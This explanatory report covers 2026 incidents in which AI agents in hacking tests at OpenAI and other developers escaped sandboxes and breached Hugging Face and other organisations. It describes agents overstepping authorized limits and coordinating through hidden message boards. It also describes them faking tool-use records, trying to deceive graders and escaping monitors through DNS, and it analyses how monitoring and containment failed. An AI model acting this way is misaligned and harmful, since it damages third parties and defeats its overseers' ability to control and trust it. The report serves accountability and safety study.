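| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, which they allow to continue |
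| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to connect its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

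On 27 June, staff established that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Eight days later, after the crash, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They removed the shared password and blocked the known route to administrator access, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling this incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

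### The intrusion

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Some got stuck, looked for help and found one another. On 10 July, an agent came across login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to extract secrets from its servers and then run their own commands there.

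In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and got credentials for its internal messaging. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

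### From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's responders discovered the company's connection to the breach when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online.

In its first statement, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "unprecedented" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI also described its test environment as "highly isolated" and included a chart of how well recent models perform at long cyber operations. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called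 the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach that week. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

On 28 July OpenAI added that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This carefully worded defence presented the breach as irrelevant to upcoming releases, but it covered only the Hugging Face incident. In August, OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as its next flagship, Astra, had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI said that Astra had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That may be a real difference, but readers of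 the July statement could not have known about the 19 July incident.

### "Outlier" and "warning shot"

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, the technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the post, the company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In the technical report, it described the breach as an "outlier scenario" caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led agents away from their goals.

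These descriptions suggest different conclusions. A warning shot is useful because it provides strong evidence about other models and tests, which an outlier does not.

OpenAI's own evidence supports the view that the breach was a warning shot. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, in different training runs and tests, and they built a new message board within about a day of the restart in July. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, because agents that broke the rules completed their tasks. OpenAI was candid in disclosing these findings, which make it hard to accept the description of the breach as "unexpected".

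OpenAI supported its account with several more specific claims.

| OpenAI's claim | Kind of evidence | Defence it serves |
|---|---|---|
| The test ran without production safeguards | Fact about the test setup | Interpretive: the product that OpenAI had assessed did not fail |
| Infrastructure compromise can fall over 100-fold in the production setup | Measurement from a new test, used to suggest what would have happened | Interpretive |
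| Current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | Retrospective counterfactual | Redemption: OpenAI has fixed the gap |
| No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Measurement | Relevance: the test conditions were unusual |

### The missing safeguards

OpenAI's customers use its models with several layers of protection. Separate programs called classifiers block dangerous cyber requests. Standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without these protections.

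OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers. To measure how well a model can hack, testers must let it try, because a model that refuses would look less capable than it is. The breach therefore does not necessarily contradict the system card's claims about the released Sol.

Switching off the classifiers made OpenAI more dependent on the sandbox to contain a model it had deliberately left free to carry out attacks. The sandbox failed, but OpenAI's technical report has a heading stating that these evaluations "were conducted in a secure environment".

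The reason for switching off the classifiers also does not apply to every missing protection. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous or disallowed behaviour, would not have stopped anyone from measuring hacking skill. OpenAI already used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but acknowledged in the blog post that these monitors did not run on the tests involved in the breach.

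### A hundredfold reduction

After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model has the instructions and surrounding software used in production.

OpenAI measured this reduction but reported it loosely. It did not give the rates before and after, or the number of runs. It attributed the reduction to ChatGPT's production setup in one passage of the technical report and to that of Codex, its coding tool, in another. It called the experiments preliminary only in the Codex passage. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than a typical one. If one run in ten originally compromised infrastructure, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 1,000. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, OpenAI would need about 3,000 runs without a compromise.

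It is also unclear what the figure implies about the July attack. About 700 agents took part, and a hundredth of that is seven. Seven might have been enough, because the attack depended on a few discoveries that agents then shared, but so few agents might never have found one another.

If the figure is right, OpenAI could apparently have made the original test much less dangerous with little loss to the measurement, since telling a model to leave other systems alone need not make it any worse at attacking its assigned program. OpenAI instead used simpler, generic instructions for its research models.

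### More than a day's warning

OpenAI wrote that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". Nobody can observe whether this would have happened, but OpenAI based the claim on running its monitors over records of the incident.

The claim about detection is modest. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so a monitor had about three days to detect them. Many agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor improved in this way ought to detect the same incident, so its success is weaker evidence that it would detect a different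 one. OpenAI also didn't publish a false-alarm rate, which affects how seriously tired staff take a page at night.

The claim's main weakness is that an alert doesn't stop anything by itself. OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and its staff correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue. An OpenAI team had noticed similar activity about six weeks before the breach. An extra day's warning would have helped only if people had responded differently. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the June failure more directly than a better monitor does.

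### The tasks nobody had solved

For 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the breach. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

That is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board. It doesn't fully separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of time, because agents that cannot finish keep working, and OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join in.

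Tasks that were never solved are not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, which would be at least 269 tasks. That figure may differ from the number of never-solved tasks because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how a model had obtained the flag, so a model could pass an impossible task by another route.

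The finding is only a partial defence, because it explains what triggered the agents' behaviour but doesn't show that the trigger was unusual. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot ensure every task in its large training runs is solvable as intended, and the agent that left the first note in May was also stuck on a task with a missing file. Customers will also give agents impossible tasks, usually by accident.

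### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI used almost the same sentence about the missed warnings in both of its August accounts. In the technical report, it wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote "should have" instead of "could have".

The difference may be accidental, but it changes what OpenAI admits. Saying that it "could have" responded earlier means only that an earlier response was possible, whereas "should have" also means that OpenAI fell short of a standard. Such an admission matters in a negligence claim, as the ChatGPT lawsuits show.

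The facts support "should have", at least for June, because staff had worked out at the time that agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems. They may reasonably have thought that strange network activity was normal in a hacking test, and nobody had yet seen a group of agents attack another company. But once the agents were moving through the network around their sandbox, one of the test's safety assumptions had already failed.

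Neither account is complete on its own. The blog post uses a franker verb than the technical report, but it mentions only the late-May observation and the July outage. Only the technical report mentions the decision to let the test continue on 27 June.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

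They read messages from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first visit they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this material, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first messages in May, the late-May observation, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to exclude how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were effective, how OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not set out to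 confirm its claims, so nobody independent has checked the hundredfold reduction or the extra day's warning. The investigators thought it likely that the missing classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

METR had wanted more access than the investigators were given. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR considers necessary for a thorough inquiry, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to it.

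### What they found

About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol. The agents divided up work, issued assignments and developed rules for pausing actions. Some took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest.

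The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in the attack. In its blog post, OpenAI gives more attention to the agents that refused and concludes that some ethical boundaries could remain active, but the investigators found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what agents did.

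The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July, and again in its August technical report, that the models were after test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

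OpenAI's blog post comes closer to this account than its technical report does. The distinction matters for choosing a fix, because hiding the answers more securely would not have deterred agents that already had them. A model that tries to deceive whoever grades it is also more worrying than one that copies answers.

OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that no attempt it had seen to falsify records of the agents' tool use had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues, however, found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had successfully faked some of these records. One transcript shows an ordinary command with a result that the command could not have produced. OpenAI may have meant that the logs accurately recorded whatever the tools returned, including the false results. Even so, the transcripts could mislead someone about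 what an agent had done. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible.

### The limits they stated

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They estimated that they were missing a little under 10% of the activity on the board by the agents under study, and could not rule out more sophisticated tampering with the transcripts.

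OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators wrote that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access to AI incidents that the NTSB has to transport accidents, by law if companies would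 not grant it voluntarily.

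## After the breach: OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, repairs and later incidents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. If the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI's policy required it to stop developing them until it had worked out stronger safeguards.

### The definition and the duty to halt

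A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates. The first is that the model can, without human help, develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

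*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's duty to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". On that wording, OpenAI can resume development once it has specified the standards, even if it has not yet met them.

Several safety advocates told Nolan in July that the breach seemed to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" would put the models over the threshold, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation and would have the required safeguards in place before it continued.

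Johnson also gave the best counterargument, which is that "all severity levels" might mean a model has to find the most serious kinds of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's kernel, its innermost part. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had gained "root" access, or complete administrative control, on one Hugging Face server. That doesn't show they could find such flaws in many well-defended systems.

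But this ambiguity affects only the first condition. The second doesn't mention severity, and the agents had devised the attack on Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it as a goal. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, because its users had left login credentials exposed on the internet. It could also have argued that what hundreds of agents did by sharing discoveries is weak evidence of what one model can do. Both arguments are reasonable, but a threshold that excludes what many copies of a model can do together would not cover the main danger seen in July.

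OpenAI made neither argument to Fortune, which published Nolan's article. It did not answer her specific questions about the threshold, and a spokesperson instead pointed to a review overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over the lower threshold, "High". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High, and critics said the company had omitted the misalignment safeguards this rating required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July breach clearly had that ability.

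### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In the same post, it confirmed that it had assessed Sol as High and wrote that Astra had not taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

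On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained root access on a hardened operating system.

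OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had not designated the research model behind most of the July breach as Critical. Its blog post of 26 August gives that model no cyber rating. None of the three posts from August and September explains why the breach fell short of the threshold. Astra's laboratory results may well be stronger evidence under the first condition, because they involved better-defended software, but they don't show whether the earlier model met the second condition.

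In practice, OpenAI stopped using the research model, since it quarantined the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A formal rating would still have helped outsiders understand how OpenAI interprets its own definition, and whether an attack on a real company counts for as much as a test score.

The designation also came too late to trigger a halt. OpenAI announced it in the same post where it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, four days after restarting its largest training run. By the time Astra was officially Critical, OpenAI considered its obligations met. Read charitably, OpenAI had taken precautions from the moment it suspected the rating, which is better than waiting for certainty. But the timing made it almost impossible for outsiders to enforce the duty to halt, or even to see whether OpenAI was following it.

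### Revising the framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025 to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes.

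Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the next revision of the framework was a response to the breach and to Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework so that it covered training as well as release. That would close a gap, because the July breach happened during internal testing. But OpenAI used the same two conditions for Critical in September as in early August, and it does not appear to have published a revised framework by the start of December. It has instead added new procedures alongside the old document.

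It is also unclear how OpenAI organises the people who apply the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

Much of the work OpenAI interrupted was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes.

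| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Immediately after the July breach came to light | OpenAI restarted them case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks, following the July breach | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
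| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | From 7 August | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| All training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | From 20 September, by OpenAI's count | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | OpenAI cancelled it but kept the base model for further training |

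*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the August pause as covering only "some aspects" of training. Even so, both the pause and the repairs were a burden on OpenAI. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this could include tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

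OpenAI promised three main technical repairs. It would isolate its test environments better, so that "a single compromise of a workload or supporting service does not, by itself" open a route to the internet. It would monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models as capable as Sol used tools. And it would train models to stop when a task was impossible, to distrust instructions from unknown agents and to stay within their permissions. It also promised clearer rules about who could stop a run.

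The early evidence on training looked good. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted decoy targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 300 attempts among 10,000 agents. A model might also behave well because it recognises a decoy, a problem OpenAI raised later that month.

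OpenAI's account of the July breach also became more confident. In August it reported that production safeguards could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On 1 September it said it believed those safeguards "would have prevented" the breach. It cited retrospective testing but gave no figures for the stronger claim.

### 20 September

The repairs first failed publicly less than three weeks later. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in training had to work out from clues who wrote a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. It then began testing its network access.

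The agent found a way out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up website addresses, because the training environment's DNS server could reach the public internet. It sent questions in the form of address lookups to a public service, which passed them to an outside chatbot. Its first attempts timed out, so it made its script wait longer and eventually received the reply "The capital of France is Paris". It then sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or set up a connection through DNS.

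Nobody appears to have been harmed, and Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones. It was still a direct test of what OpenAI had said in August. A single gap let an agent reach the internet without breaking into a supporting service. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the agent. It had described this kind of protection a month earlier, so the August controls either did not yet cover this environment or did not work as designed.

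Monitoring detected the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a human reviewer started work three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In July, by contrast, OpenAI needed about a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

The response was slower. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. For alerts with the highest severity rating, responders were now supposed to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity within 30 minutes. If this alert had that rating, they took about five times as long.

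OpenAI's review then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. Monitors had not given all of them the expected severity. Some alerts were also misread as failed escapes because the agent had not obtained the information it wanted. This is a serious monitoring error, because an agent that reaches the internet has escaped even if it gets nothing useful there.

In an unusually precise explanation, OpenAI said its safety case for the run had assumed that "the model could not access the live internet" and that its monitors would notice any escape. The incident disproved the first assumption. The second held for the agent that asked about France, but the other DNS cases cast doubt on it. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system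 further. It did not cite the absence of harm to defend the safety case's conclusion.

It also disclosed that the grader had already been penalising this behaviour correctly, so training against the behaviour had not been enough to prevent it, at least at that stage of the run.

### Incidents that came to light late

Other incidents became public at about the same time but happened before the repairs. On 18 June an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal and opened some private files as well as public ones. Australian officials said it had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government 30 days later.

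The June incident weakens OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face breach as an "outlier", though it happened before the August repairs and so can't show that they failed. The Medicare agent went where it shouldn't while looking up spending figures, so this kind of behavior doesn't require an impossible hacking task or a message board full of other agents. OpenAI had known about the incident for 15 days when it published its blog post on the breach, but the post doesn't mention it. The company may have wanted to finish investigating and inform the Australians first, but the incident was relevant evidence for readers trying to judge how unusual the breach was.

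OpenAI's review later found many more cases, and by late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mediafax lists examples such as agents using exposed passwords or getting round subscription barriers. Readers would need to know when each case occurred and which safeguards were running then to judge the repairs from these cases. The total may have risen because OpenAI searched more thoroughly, rather than because its agents behaved worse.

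### Eleven days

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that weaknesses in open-source software and in its own services let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". Some also exchanged messages with agents from which they were supposed to be isolated. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses.

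This was a good way to test a repair, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result. It also means that several routes were still open after two months of work following the July breach. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws before training resumed, and that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That wording doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or that were easy to exploit but visible to the monitors.

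OpenAI had stated in advance what it would do before resuming training, but it decided for itself that it had done enough, and it published these findings on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the July breach, reported the results of a separate, external pilot review of OpenAI's systems from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

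### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scrapped the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more inclined to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the September pause did not cover this model.

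On 1 September OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date". That may have been true, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version. Since July, OpenAI had also been training its models to stay within authorised limits. Developers have to measure a repair made through training again each time they change the model, whereas a sandbox repair can stay in place. In October OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

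### A safety case for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents. It doesn't cover how the developer or its customers use a model after training.

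According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean their training data and penalise attempts to cheat. They should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and also attack every service the model could reach. They should keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and have alerts that pause a run automatically. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read that reasoning.

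Each of these practices implies a claim that a safety case would have to establish. The right-hand column below gives an inference about what would invalidate that claim.

| What the developer has to show | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | A grader gives high marks to agents that broke the rules |
| The model cannot reach the live internet | An agent makes a successful outside connection |
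| Monitors catch misaligned actions in time | A later review finds actions that monitors missed or underrated |
| Behaviour in tests resembles behaviour elsewhere | The model recognises tests more often than a preset limit allows |
| Investigators can rely on the records | An agent or employee manages to alter them |

By the end of September, OpenAI had already reported events that would contradict each of the first three claims. These events are a reason to expect the first safety cases that make these claims to fail. They are also a reason to write such cases, because a developer that has committed itself to the claims will find it harder to describe an escape as a near miss.

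The proposal would be more useful if developers published the cases. OpenAI evidently had one for the run it stopped on 20 September, but the public learned the case's assumptions only because one of them failed. An outside expert who had read "the model could not access the live internet" beforehand might have asked about DNS, which attackers have long used to smuggle data out of closed networks.

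By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also states that frontier training should run without live internet access and that OpenAI should not rely on sandboxes alone. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither body is an independent regulator like those that must accept a nuclear plant's safety case.

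### Restraint or repeated failure

OpenAI presents the pauses and the shelved model as evidence that its approach works. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in August that he expected confidence in safety "to increasingly set the pace of AI development". This view has considerable merit, since OpenAI gave up time and computing power in a competitive market and twice stopped work without a regulator ordering it to. Thezvi, who is often critical of the company, praised it for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and for being "loud about it", and thought the safety-case proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it.

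Thezvi is less impressed by how OpenAI reached this point. In August he guessed that heavier use of reinforcement learning was producing so much visible misalignment that the company could "no longer pretend not to notice". On this view, OpenAI paused because its earlier safeguards had failed, and it will keep having to pause as long as its training methods stay the same.

Of the three episodes, GPT-6.1 Astra best supports OpenAI's view, because tests found a fault before release and the company acted on the results, although Altman described the decision as being in the normal course of business. The July breach supports it least, because outsiders had to stop the attack. The September incident falls in between. Containment failed and people reacted slowly, but OpenAI itself found the escape within minutes and then stopped far more than the run in which it had happened.

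At the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed that the whole industry should limit how far AI systems exceed human abilities, and that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they cited the September pause as a safety decision that hurt OpenAI competitively. It did, but the pause was also OpenAI's response to an agent that had escaped. Their second principle closely resembles what the Preparedness Framework already required of OpenAI for Critical models. They suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Altman and Brockman also did not specify who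 would enforce the limits.

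## Anthropic, Meta and Google: breaches during contractor-run tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. It found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests with Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also attacked real organisations in Irregular's tests.

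The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers told Claude it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model attacked an unrelated company after its assigned target shut down, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

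### Four disclosures in seven weeks

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the breach happened | From January 2026 | Before late July | May 2026 |
| When the developer knew | 24 July for three cases, August for a fourth | Late July | Late July |
| Who made it public | Anthropic, on 30 July and 9 September | Meta, on 5 August | *The Wall Street Journal*, on 18 September |
| Whom the developer blamed | At first a misunderstanding with Irregular, later also its models | A misconfiguration involving Irregular | Nobody; it said its safety checks had worked |
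| What evidence it released | Detailed accounts, experiments and one full transcript | A statement | A statement that left out the victims' names and the version of Gemini |

Anthropic did best on most of these points. It found the first three cases itself, within two days of starting to look, and the two victims it could reach had not noticed the breaches. It told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI heard from Irregular two days later and disclosed its own case on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026), so Anthropic's search probably led to the discovery of the other developers' breaches as well.

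Meta offered a narrower defence, saying that its model had not escaped from a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack. Irregular used almost the same words in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The description may be accurate, but it is only partly reassuring, because a model that can break into a company without advanced techniques can do so wherever someone leaves a connection open.

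Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told all four developers in late July. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini guessed a password to get into one company's systems and used credentials it found online to get into others. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three cases and that Google made sure the companies knew.

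The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* gives Google's reasons for staying silent. Google said that the model had done no damage and had disconnected on discovering its mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays them to report what they find. However, Gemini was looking for a hidden file rather than reporting flaws, and Google did not learn of the intrusions until about two months after they happened.

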